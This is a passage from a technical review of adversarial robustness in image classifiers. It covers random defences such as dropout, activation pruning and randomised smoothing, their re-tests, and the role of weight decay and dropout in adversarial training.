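PGD can do well even with one mask per step, because the errors partly cancel over many steps. If each step has a 31% chance of moving a pixel the wrong way, about 69 out of 100 small steps move it the right way. The pixel still ends up on the correct side, unless the gradient changes a lot along the way.

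Wang and colleagues sampled 50 gradients for one CIFAR-10 image at several drop rates and found that the gradients varied more at higher rates. This variance mainly increases the number of masks an attacker has to sample, although Wang and colleagues regard it as the key to the defence. Raising the drop rate from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance of inverted dropout noise nine times as large, so the attacker needs roughly nine times as many masks for the same precision. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

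With dropout, the attacker may not need to sample. A network with dropout switched off approximates the average of its thinned networks, so the attacker can also use it to estimate the average gradient with little compute.

The game-theory argument is mainly that randomness could still help if different masks had different weaknesses, since no single change would then fool most of them. But the thinned networks these masks produce share weights and train on the same task. Even separately trained networks tend to share weaknesses, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with an ensemble of twelve.

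### Re-tests of the moving target

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and concluded that seven, including stochastic activation pruning, relied on masked gradients. They attacked stochastic activation pruning on CIFAR-10 with many gradient steps, averaging ten random gradients at each, and reported an accuracy of 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). Even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs, accuracy at the larger budget was below 10%.

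These figures were unreliable. Dhillon and Carlini, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, published a joint correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The attackers had written their own version of the defence, and a mistake in it made pruning weaker than it should have been. Their attack did not work against a correct version, but a new attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the defence does fail. The correction also shows that averaging over ten masks is not always enough to break a random defence.

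Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), four of whom had worked on the 2018 defensive dropout paper, re-tested the method in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*. They used the same CIFAR-10 architecture, with the random layer in the same part of the network. They attacked the network with PGD at several L∞ budgets, again aiming at chosen wrong classes. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, averaged over the budgets, and the standard deviation of the gradient across masks.

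| Defence at prediction time | Clean accuracy | Variation in the gradient | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.17% | 0 | 29.18% |
| Activation pruning | 79.16% | 0.03 | 29.40% |
| Dropout, drop rate 0.1 | 79.08% | 0.11 | 29.60% |
| Dropout, drop rate 0.3 | 78.65% | 0.23 | 29.63% |
| Dropout, drop rate 0.7 | 76.02% | 0.52 | 32.62% |

At the highest drop rate, dropout stopped an extra 3.4% of attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD succeeded in every attack on dropout and on activation pruning, even though it made no allowance for the randomness. Averaging over ten masks or switching dropout off while preparing the attack helped the attacker only marginally.

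Pruning did worse here than in Dhillon and colleagues' experiments, which may be because it acted on only one layer and added very little noise. The result for dropout is harder to explain. In 2018, the attack succeeded only 43.33% of the time against the same architecture and drop rate, even though it could make changes of any size. The obvious explanation is that the earlier attack was poor at finding changes that fool the network.

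The 2019 paper proposes a different random defence. It trains several versions of parts of the network separately and switches between them at random, so the variants have no single network at their centre. PGD attacks at 8/255 succeeded 51.1% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. This supports the view that random variants protect better when they have different weaknesses. However, the method comes with no proof, and the 51.1% figure is for attacks aimed at one chosen class. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer has an easier task.

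Athalye and colleagues published a list of warning signs for masked gradients. The signs include unbounded attacks that fail, one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, and random searches that succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), particularly for defences that add noise inside the network. The signs don't appear in every case of masking, so a defence can show none of them and still fail against an attack designed for it.

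Dropout can look very effective in tests without an attack that averages over masks. *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (Goel, 2020) used dropout at prediction time in three layers of an MNIST classifier. Accuracy under PGD rose from 20% to 62.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. Goel recommends the method for phones and other small devices because it needs little computation. But he reports no averaging attack, and he chose the drop rates partly by their accuracy on adversarial test images. Given the results on CIFAR-10, much of this improvement may come from noisy gradients.

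### The random-spiking comparison

In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) tested nine schemes, including Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs averaged per prediction. Averaging steadies the output, but it also brings the network closer to a fixed function, which an attacker can target like any other.

The paper's own proposal, random spiking, acts after the first convolutional layer. It replaces the outputs of randomly chosen units with random values from the layer's current range, whereas dropout sets them to zero. The table gives the average L2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

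| Dataset | Standard network | Dropout | Random spiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.12 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Dropout made no difference on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network slightly easier to fool. When Ge and colleagues made adversarial examples on separately trained copies of a network and tried them on the original, the standard and dropout networks were generally the most vulnerable.

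Random spiking roughly doubled the change needed on the two harder datasets, but it raised the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images from 4.38% to 5.59%. To simulate an attacker who knows about the defence, Ge and colleagues also attacked eight trained copies of each network at once. Spiking kept its advantage, with an average change of 0.49 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.25 for standard networks and 0.26 for dropout. Because this attack averages over training runs rather than over the random values inside one network, noisy gradients may still account for part of the advantage.

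### Detecting adversarial inputs by disagreement

A system can try to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them all correctly. The spread of predictions in Monte Carlo dropout is a possible sign that an input is adversarial.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on this idea. It runs the input through the network many times, measures how much each class's probability varies across the runs, and adds up the variances. For example, if four runs of a two-class network give the first class probabilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.94, the total variance is 0.0001. If they give 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the total is 0.185, and the detector is more likely to flag the input as adversarial.

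The detector combines this variance with an estimate of how densely the training examples surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. Feinman and colleagues expected high variance to reveal adversarial examples close to the normal data and low density to reveal those further away, where the network can be confidently wrong.

In some tests, the combined detector reached an ROC-AUC of 90% or more. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial example higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing would give 50%. The harmless inputs included images with random noise, so the detector was not simply reacting to any disturbance.

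The choice of uncertainty measure matters. Suppose that in one case every run gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, while in a second case half the runs give the first class 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is also the same, at one bit. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs from that value. It is zero in the first case, where every run's prediction indicates that the image is ambiguous, and about 0.92 bits in the second, where the predictions conflict.

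Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argue that this makes mutual information better for detection. They also find that Monte Carlo dropout can be overconfident, and propose combining several dropout networks to improve the uncertainty estimate.

An attack can flip a linear model's prediction without changing the spread of its predictions under dropout. For example, a linear model might have 100 inputs, 55 equal to 1 and 45 equal to −1, with every weight equal to 0.1. Its score is 1. With inverted dropout at a keep probability of 0.5, the variance of the score is Σ xⱼ²wⱼ², which is also 1. Lowering every input by 0.2 changes the score to −1 and flips the prediction, but the variance is 0.01 × (55 × 0.8² + 45 × 1.2²), which is still 1. A detector that uses only the spread of this model's predictions cannot distinguish the original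 inputs from the altered ones.

With dropout left on, a deep network's predictions often vary more on adversarial examples than on ordinary inputs. A detector can use this variation to flag adversarial examples, but its score is a function of the input, so an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that the network misclassifies consistently. Agreement between thinned networks is weak evidence that they are right, because they share weights and can make the same mistake.

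Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Many failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was present, and all ten failed against attackers who did. Feinman and colleagues' method held up better than most. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes this method, which combines density and dropout uncertainty, as the most robust of the ten against white-box attacks. Like the moving target, the detector probably failed because an attacker can sample many masks to estimate its average behaviour and then attack that average.

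### Randomised smoothing

Randomness can guarantee robustness if the noise limits how much any attack can change the outcome. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the class predicted most often.

An attacker who moves the input by δ moves the centre of the noise distribution by the same amount. If δ is short compared with the standard deviation σ of the noise, the old and new distributions overlap heavily. The network then sees many of the same noisy images about as often as before, so the vote shares can't change much, whatever the network computes. If the winning class has a share of at least p_A, where p_A is above one half, the prediction cannot change for any L2 perturbation shorter than

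σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, this radius is 0.64. The argument does not depend on noisy gradients, so a better attack cannot overturn the result. In practice the system estimates p_A from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

The guarantee has a drawback. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the following results for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

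| L2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| 0.25 | 60.2% | 54.1% |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| 0.75 | 26.1% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 23.2% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 9.34% |

More noise gives guarantees at larger distances but lowers accuracy on clean images. The guarantees also cover little of the usual L∞ test, because a radius of 0.5 includes every L∞ attack only up to a budget of about 2.3/255.

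### Randomised ablation

Randomised ablation is closer to dropout. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) hide all but a small random subset of an image's pixels and have the network classify what remains. They repeat this with many subsets and take a vote. This gives a robustness guarantee against L0 attacks, which are limited in how many pixels they can change.

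The proof needs only counting. A changed pixel can affect a vote only if the random subset includes it. If an image has d pixels, the system keeps k of them and the attacker changes m, the probability that a subset includes at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − m, k) / C(d, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attacker can influence at most a share Δ of the votes. If the winning class keeps more than half of all votes even after losing that share, the prediction cannot change.

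Suppose a system keeps 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and 90% of all subsets lead to the answer "7".

| Pixels changed | Votes the attacker can influence | Smallest remaining share for "7" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.6% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 52.2% |
| 9 | 41.4% | 48.6% |

The prediction is therefore safe against any change to eight pixels. If nine pixels change, the guarantee no longer holds, although an attack may still fail. Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST test images against changes to eight pixels.

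The proof requires that most of the votes are unaffected by the attacker's changes. Ablation therefore gives no protection of this kind against an L∞ attacker, who can change every pixel slightly and so reach every subset. Dropout on hidden units has the same problem even when the attacker changes a single pixel, because that pixel can affect most of the units in a fully connected layer and hardly any mask would remove its influence.

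### A recent hybrid

Dhar and colleagues observe that attacks which average over a network's internal noise have often defeated random defences that lack a proof of robustness. Their system, HyCAS, combines input noise with random filters and attention noise inside the network, and limits how much each block of layers can amplify a change in its input. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, they report a certified accuracy of 56.7% at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 43.4% for standard smoothing.

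The paper argues that each block at most doubles the length of a change, and that a network of stacked blocks does too. The second claim needs more support than the first provides, since two blocks that each double a change could together quadruple it.

HyCAS also improved accuracy under L∞ attacks by up to 3.1 percentage points over earlier defences, with the largest gain on photographs of skin lesions. However, if the attacks did not average over all the random parts of the network, noisy gradients alone could have produced a gain of this size. The L2 certificate does not rule this out.

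## Weight decay and dropout inside adversarial training

Weight decay of ordinary strength gives a CIFAR-10 network no robust accuracy on its own, but it can add several percentage points when combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training is more prone to overfitting than ordinary training, so a regulariser has more overfitting to prevent. Researchers have studied weight decay in adversarial training in some detail, but dropout much less.

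### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers rarely get worse on test images when training continues after they have fitted the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained classifiers do. They trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with unusually wide layers, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150.

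Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the robust test error (the share of test images that the network misclassifies under attack) fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so an engineer who watched only clean test error would have kept the less robust network.

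The same thing happened on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Other groups have found similar declines. In *CausalAdv* (2021), a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 51.92% to about 44%. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.29% to 41.08%, so the decline is not specific to PGD.

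Excess network size does not explain robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network, its lowest robust error fell to 41.8% and its final robust error to 48.8%, but a gap of seven points remained. Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of suddenly did not prevent the overfitting either, and it made the best network from each run less robust.

One proposed cause is label noise. An adversarial training image keeps the label of the original, even if the attack has made that label less appropriate. A network that fits all these labels exactly is then partly fitting noise, and Krogh and Hertz found weight decay useful in that situation. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) tests this idea by training partly on the predictions of a robust "teacher" network instead of the original labels. With fixed settings, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from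 48.76% to 46.33%, but it rose throughout training when an algorithm chose the settings. This supports the label-noise explanation but doesn't prove it, because the teacher's softer labels could also reduce overfitting in other ways.

### Weight decay compared with early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested several remedies on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, ResNet-18. For early stopping, they set aside 1,000 training images and kept the weights that did best on those images under attack. Cutout blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last method in the table adds 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier labelled.

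| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| L2 weight decay | 46.4% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

Training to the end with any of the other remedies worked no better than early stopping. Only extra images helped significantly when combined with early stopping.

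The final error for L2 decay is uncertain, because the main text gives 55.2% and an appendix gives 51.4%. The appendix also lists a rise of 8.8 points from the lowest error, which fits 55.2%, but the text calls L2 the better of the two penalties, which fits 51.4%, because the L1 network ended at 53.0%. The best λ is also unclear, since the paper gives both 0.005 and 0.05. The conference version of *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* repeats both values, along with a misprint that puts the rise in error for L2 decay at 55.2 points. With either final error, L2 decay did at least 4.5 points worse than early stopping.

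The search covered values of λ from 0.0005 to 5. Robust overfitting persisted at the lower end of this range and disappeared at the upper end, but it disappeared only because the network performed as badly on the training images as on the test images.

The standard recipe already included weight decay with λ = 0.0005. Robust overfitting therefore occurs in networks with an ordinary amount of decay, and the experiment tested whether more would prevent it. At its most robust point, the network with tuned L2 decay still did better than the one with early stopping alone. Its clean error was 14.9%, compared with 18.2%, and its robust error was 0.3 points lower.

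Rice and colleagues also found that one defence's apparent advantage over another could come from when training stopped. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a clear advance. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack.

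### A fivefold increase in weight decay

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, looked for other training details that could distort such comparisons. Of the 21 published methods whose settings they listed, four used a λ of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. To measure the effect of this choice, they trained two Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with each value and kept the most robust network from each run.

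| Network | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers, width 10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 34 layers, width 10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 34 layers, width 10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 34 layers, width 20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| 34 layers, width 20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
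| 34 layers, width 20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

Increasing λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 5.8 points in the narrower network and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Tuning λ for clean accuracy would have given little reason to prefer any of the three values.

Networks trained with weaker decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. To test whether earlier overfitting fully explained their lower robustness, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate for these networks after 40 passes instead of 100, before overfitting set in. The networks matched the clean accuracy of the one trained with λ = 0.0005 but were still less robust. Decay therefore seems to do more than delay overfitting, although the earlier cut also gave these networks less training at the high learning rate.

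Plots of the decision boundary are consistent with the AutoAttack results. For individual images, Pang and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice of the input space, with one axis along a PGD attack and the other in a random direction, and coloured the regions by whether the network predicted correctly. The boundary lay further from the image with λ = 0.0005 than with λ = 0.0001, which indicates a larger margin. Each slice shows only two of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, so the plots are weaker evidence than the AutoAttack results.

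The finding also held for TRADES. The original implementation used λ = 0.0002. Changing this to 0.0005 in the wider network raised clean accuracy from 85.48% to 86.43% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.59% to 54.39%. The best earlier entry on the AutoAttack leaderboard without extra data had 53.74%, so changing λ alone put TRADES back in first place. Chance is unlikely to explain the gains, because five runs of the narrower network with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points. Two forms of adversarial training that need less computation gained less from the same change, 1.1 and 1.4 points.

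These values of λ apply to gradient descent with momentum and do not carry over to other optimisers. With AdamW, the narrower network reached only 45.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.19% for gradient descent. AdamW's learning rate was 0.0001, so if λ stayed at the default of 0.0005, decoupled decay would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.2% over roughly 43,000 steps. AdamW may therefore have done badly partly because it had almost no decay.

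Pang and colleagues also state that robustness is more sensitive than clean accuracy to such settings after training without adversarial examples. Their experiment shows that clean accuracy hardly depends on λ, but they report no robust accuracy for those networks, so it supports only half of the claim. Brooks and colleagues' result for λ = 0.0005 suggests that any benefit at that strength is too small for the usual test to detect.

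### How the two results fit together

Rice and colleagues found that extra weight decay could not replace early stopping, while Pang and colleagues found that more weight decay made networks much more robust. These results are compatible because the two groups studied different ranges of the weight decay coefficient λ. Rice and colleagues started at 0.0005 and went up, whereas Pang and colleagues got their large gains by raising λ to 0.0005 from lower values.

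The two groups also evaluated their networks at different points in training. In their comparison of remedies, Rice and colleagues judged weight decay mainly by the network at the end of a 200-pass run, after 100 passes at reduced learning rates. Pang and colleagues trained for 110 passes, only ten of them at reduced rates, and then picked the most robust network from each run. They therefore used early stopping for every network, whatever the value of λ.

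The two studies' results agree closely where they overlap. With λ = 0.0005, Pang and colleagues' best ResNet-18 had a robust error of 46.4% under ten-step PGD. Rice and colleagues report 46.7% for their best network with the standard recipe and 46.4% with stronger, tuned decay. Too little decay thus reduces robustness by several points even with early stopping, while raising decay above the usual value improves robustness little.

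Rice and colleagues tried weight decay values that were mostly a factor of ten apart, so a somewhat better value may lie between them. A later, finer search on a Wide ResNet led to a value of 0.00089.

### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) ran that search in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*. They found that with a small fixed λ, robust accuracy on validation images stopped rising steadily late in training, and that with a large one, the network could not fit the training set. Even the best fixed value left some robust overfitting.

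Their alternative adjusts λ at every step so that the weight decay keeps a constant size relative to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

λₜ = λ_awd ‖∇w‖ / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of all the weights, ‖∇w‖ is the L2 norm of the gradient on the current batch of adversarial examples, and the engineer chooses the constant λ_awd. To reduce fluctuations, the method uses a running average that weights the new value by 0.9 and the previous average by 0.1.

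For example, suppose λ_awd = 0.022, the weights have length 10, the gradient has length 0.5 and the previous average was 0.0009. The new value is 0.022 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.0011, and the running average becomes 0.00108. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient moves the weights by 0.05, and decay shortens them by 0.00108, or about 2% as much. If the gradient were twice as long, λₜ would double.

Ghiasi and colleagues trained networks with seven-step PGD on six datasets and tuned both kinds of decay, trying up to twice as many values for the fixed kind. They set aside 10% of the training images for early stopping. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and the norm of the final weights.

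| Dataset | Robust accuracy, fixed λ | Robust accuracy, adaptive λ | Weight norm, fixed λ | Weight norm, adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.19% | 50.03% | 35.58 | 7.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53% | 27.15% | 51.32 | 13.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.73% | 19.74% | 25.62 | 15.01 |
| SVHN | 44.16% | 47.10% | 102.11 | 5.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.73% | 79.24% | 14.39 | 9.05 |
| Flowers | 32.35% | 39.22% | 19.94 | 13.87 |

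Clean accuracy also improved on five of the six datasets, for example from 84.31% to 87.08% on CIFAR-10. Defences usually trade clean accuracy for robustness, so an improvement in both suggests that the networks with fixed decay had been overfitting or were otherwise poorly trained.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed λ, more than adaptive decay achieved here. Their network had six more layers and trained on all the images, but the learning-rate schedule may also matter. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the rate smoothly along a cosine curve, and Rice and colleagues had found that such schedules produce less robust networks than a sudden cut. Adaptive decay may partly compensate for a schedule that doesn't suit fixed decay.

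Another comparison on CIFAR-100 used ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. With weight decay fixed at λ = 0.0005, robust accuracy was 22.55%. Retuning λ to 0.00281 raised it to 26.38%, and adaptive decay raised it to 29.54%. Retuning fixed decay therefore accounted for more than half of the total improvement. On CIFAR-10, a slightly deeper network with ASAM and adaptive decay reached 54.04% robust and 88.55% clean accuracy.

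Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that adaptive decay helps because examples with wrong labels produce large gradients late in training. A larger gradient raises λₜ, which makes it harder for the network to fit those examples. When they gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels and trained without attacks, test accuracy was about 4 points higher with adaptive decay than with fixed decay. If robust overfitting comes from label noise, the same mechanism could explain the gain in robustness.

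### Whether smaller weights explain the gain

Adaptive decay reduced the weight norm by a factor of five on CIFAR-10, and Ghiasi and colleagues think this might contribute to the improvement in robustness. But Wide ResNets use batch normalisation, so smaller weights in the normalised layers cannot make the network less sensitive to an attacker's changes to the input.

They also note that networks with adaptive decay often had a lower penalised loss, even when it was measured with the best fixed λ. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.08, compared with 0.58 for fixed decay. Most of that difference comes from the penalty. For the network with fixed decay, the penalty is (0.00089/2) × 35.58², or about 0.56, which leaves a cross-entropy of only 0.02. For the network with adaptive decay, the same subtraction leaves about 0.06. On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy is about 0.01 with fixed decay and 1.5 with adaptive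 decay. The networks with adaptive decay therefore fitted the training set less closely, as one would expect of a method that reduces overfitting.

The effective learning rate, which rises as the weights shrink, offers a more plausible link between weight length and robustness. Under plain gradient descent, weights a fifth as long make it 25 times as high, if every layer shrinks equally. In a normalised layer with fixed decay, each step turns the weights by an angle of √(2ηλ) once their length has settled. Putting λ_awd‖∇w‖/‖w‖ in place of λ in the same balance between growth and decay gives

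η‖∇w‖ / ‖w‖ = 2λ_awd

The angle no longer depends on the learning rate. For λ_awd = 0.022, it is 0.044 radians, or 2.5 degrees. With fixed decay at λ = 0.00089, it is 0.76 degrees when η = 0.1 and 0.24 degrees when η = 0.01.

When the learning rate falls under adaptive decay, the weights shrink until the angle returns to 2.5 degrees. At equilibrium, decay removes about 0.1% of their length per step, so the weights can adjust within a few thousand steps. This would explain the small final norms. It might also explain the reduced overfitting, because in most runs by Rice and colleagues, robust overfitting began after a cut in the learning rate, when the steps became small enough to fit individual training images closely.

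This calculation ignores momentum and treats the network as a single normalised layer, so it gives only a possible mechanism. A direct test would match the effective learning rates of two networks with different weight norms, as Liu and colleagues did for language models, and then compare their robust accuracy.

### Dropout within adversarial training

Dropout has been part of adversarial training from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues used both in their maxout networks, but they did not report results for a matching network trained adversarially without dropout. Rice and colleagues did not include dropout in their comparison of remedies, and Pang and colleagues did not include it among the training choices they varied.

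The most direct evidence concerns single-step adversarial training, which replaces PGD with one gradient step to save computation. Networks trained this way can become resistant to the single-step attack while PGD still fools them, even on training images. Rice and colleagues distinguish this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, from robust overfitting, which appears only on test images and under the same attack that the network trained on.

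*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reports that earlier studies added dropout to single-step training in the usual place, after the fully connected layers, without a significant gain in robustness. In experiments with a small convolutional network on MNIST, dropout after every non-linear layer, including the convolutional ones, made the network more robust to both single-step and multi-step attacks. Too high a drop rate lowered accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs, so the proposed method varies the rate during training.

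The placement may matter because most of a convolutional network's processing happens before the fully connected layers. Still, the result shows that dropout can help prevent a failure of weak attacks on an easy dataset. It is not evidence that dropout prevents robust overfitting in networks trained with PGD.

A linear model gives some reason to expect dropout to have only a small effect during adversarial training. In the earlier 100-pixel example, dropout on clean images has no effect on the 99 unused weights because their pixels are zero. An attack with a budget of 0.1 makes those pixels non-zero, so dropout noise does act on these weights during adversarial training. With weights of 0.1 and a keep probability of 0.5, this noise typically shifts the score by about 0.1. The attack shifts the score by 0.99 through the same pixels because its changes all push in the same direction. Adversarial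 training therefore already penalises these weights far more strongly than dropout does.

A related random method has produced larger gains. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) describes FOMO, which randomly resets a share of the weights in the later layers during adversarial training. Robust accuracy on the training set fell from 92% to 69%, and the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 47.56 to about 12.54 points. These figures imply that robust test accuracy rose from about 44% to 56%. The baseline network had trained to the end, so early stopping alone would have produced part of the gain. Unlike dropout, FOMO erases what some of the weights have learned.

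### Extra data and current models

The most robust models now rely heavily on extra training images, which also reduce overfitting. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 additional images. Without the extra images, robust accuracy fell soon after the learning rate was cut. Adding them eliminated robust overfitting.

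Rebuffi and colleagues also improved robustness without outside data by keeping a running average of the weights during training and testing with that average. At each step, the new average is 99.9% of the previous average plus 0.1% of the current weights. Averaging alone still allowed some robust overfitting, because the older, more robust weights gradually fade from the average. Combining it with CutMix, which replaces part of each image with part of another, prevented this overfitting and raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points over averaging with standard random cropping. Rice and colleagues had found no such benefit from this kind of image change, but they had not averaged the weights.

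The resulting model reached 60.07% robust accuracy, a record at the time for training without outside data. The recipe used TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005, the value Pang and colleagues had recommended, and listed no dropout. Most of the later improvement came with large numbers of synthetic images. In an older copy of the RobustBench table that Carlini published, the two leading CIFAR-10 models each used 50 million synthetic images.

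| Model | Extra training images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 44.04% |
| TRADES with λ = 0.0005, 2020 | None | 54.39% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | None | 60.07% |
| Leading model in the older table, 2023 | 50 million | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues' model, which still held the record in June 2026, used 6,000 times as many synthetic images as the original training set contains. From 2021 to 2024, the record rose by 13.6 points, more than twice the gain that Pang and colleagues obtained by changing λ. This rise can't be attributed to data alone, because the models also differ in architecture and amount of computation.

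The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, has 42.67% robust accuracy. Ghiasi and colleagues reached 29.54% with a much smaller network, using adaptive weight decay and ASAM but no extra data.

RobustBench lists each model's architecture and extra data but not its weight decay or dropout rate, so readers cannot tell from the rankings how much either contributes. When a model trains on many fresh images, there is less overfitting for a regulariser to prevent. Weight decay may still affect such models by changing the effective learning rate, as it does in language models that see most of their text only once. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to retrain a leading model at several values of λ and adjust the learning rate each time.
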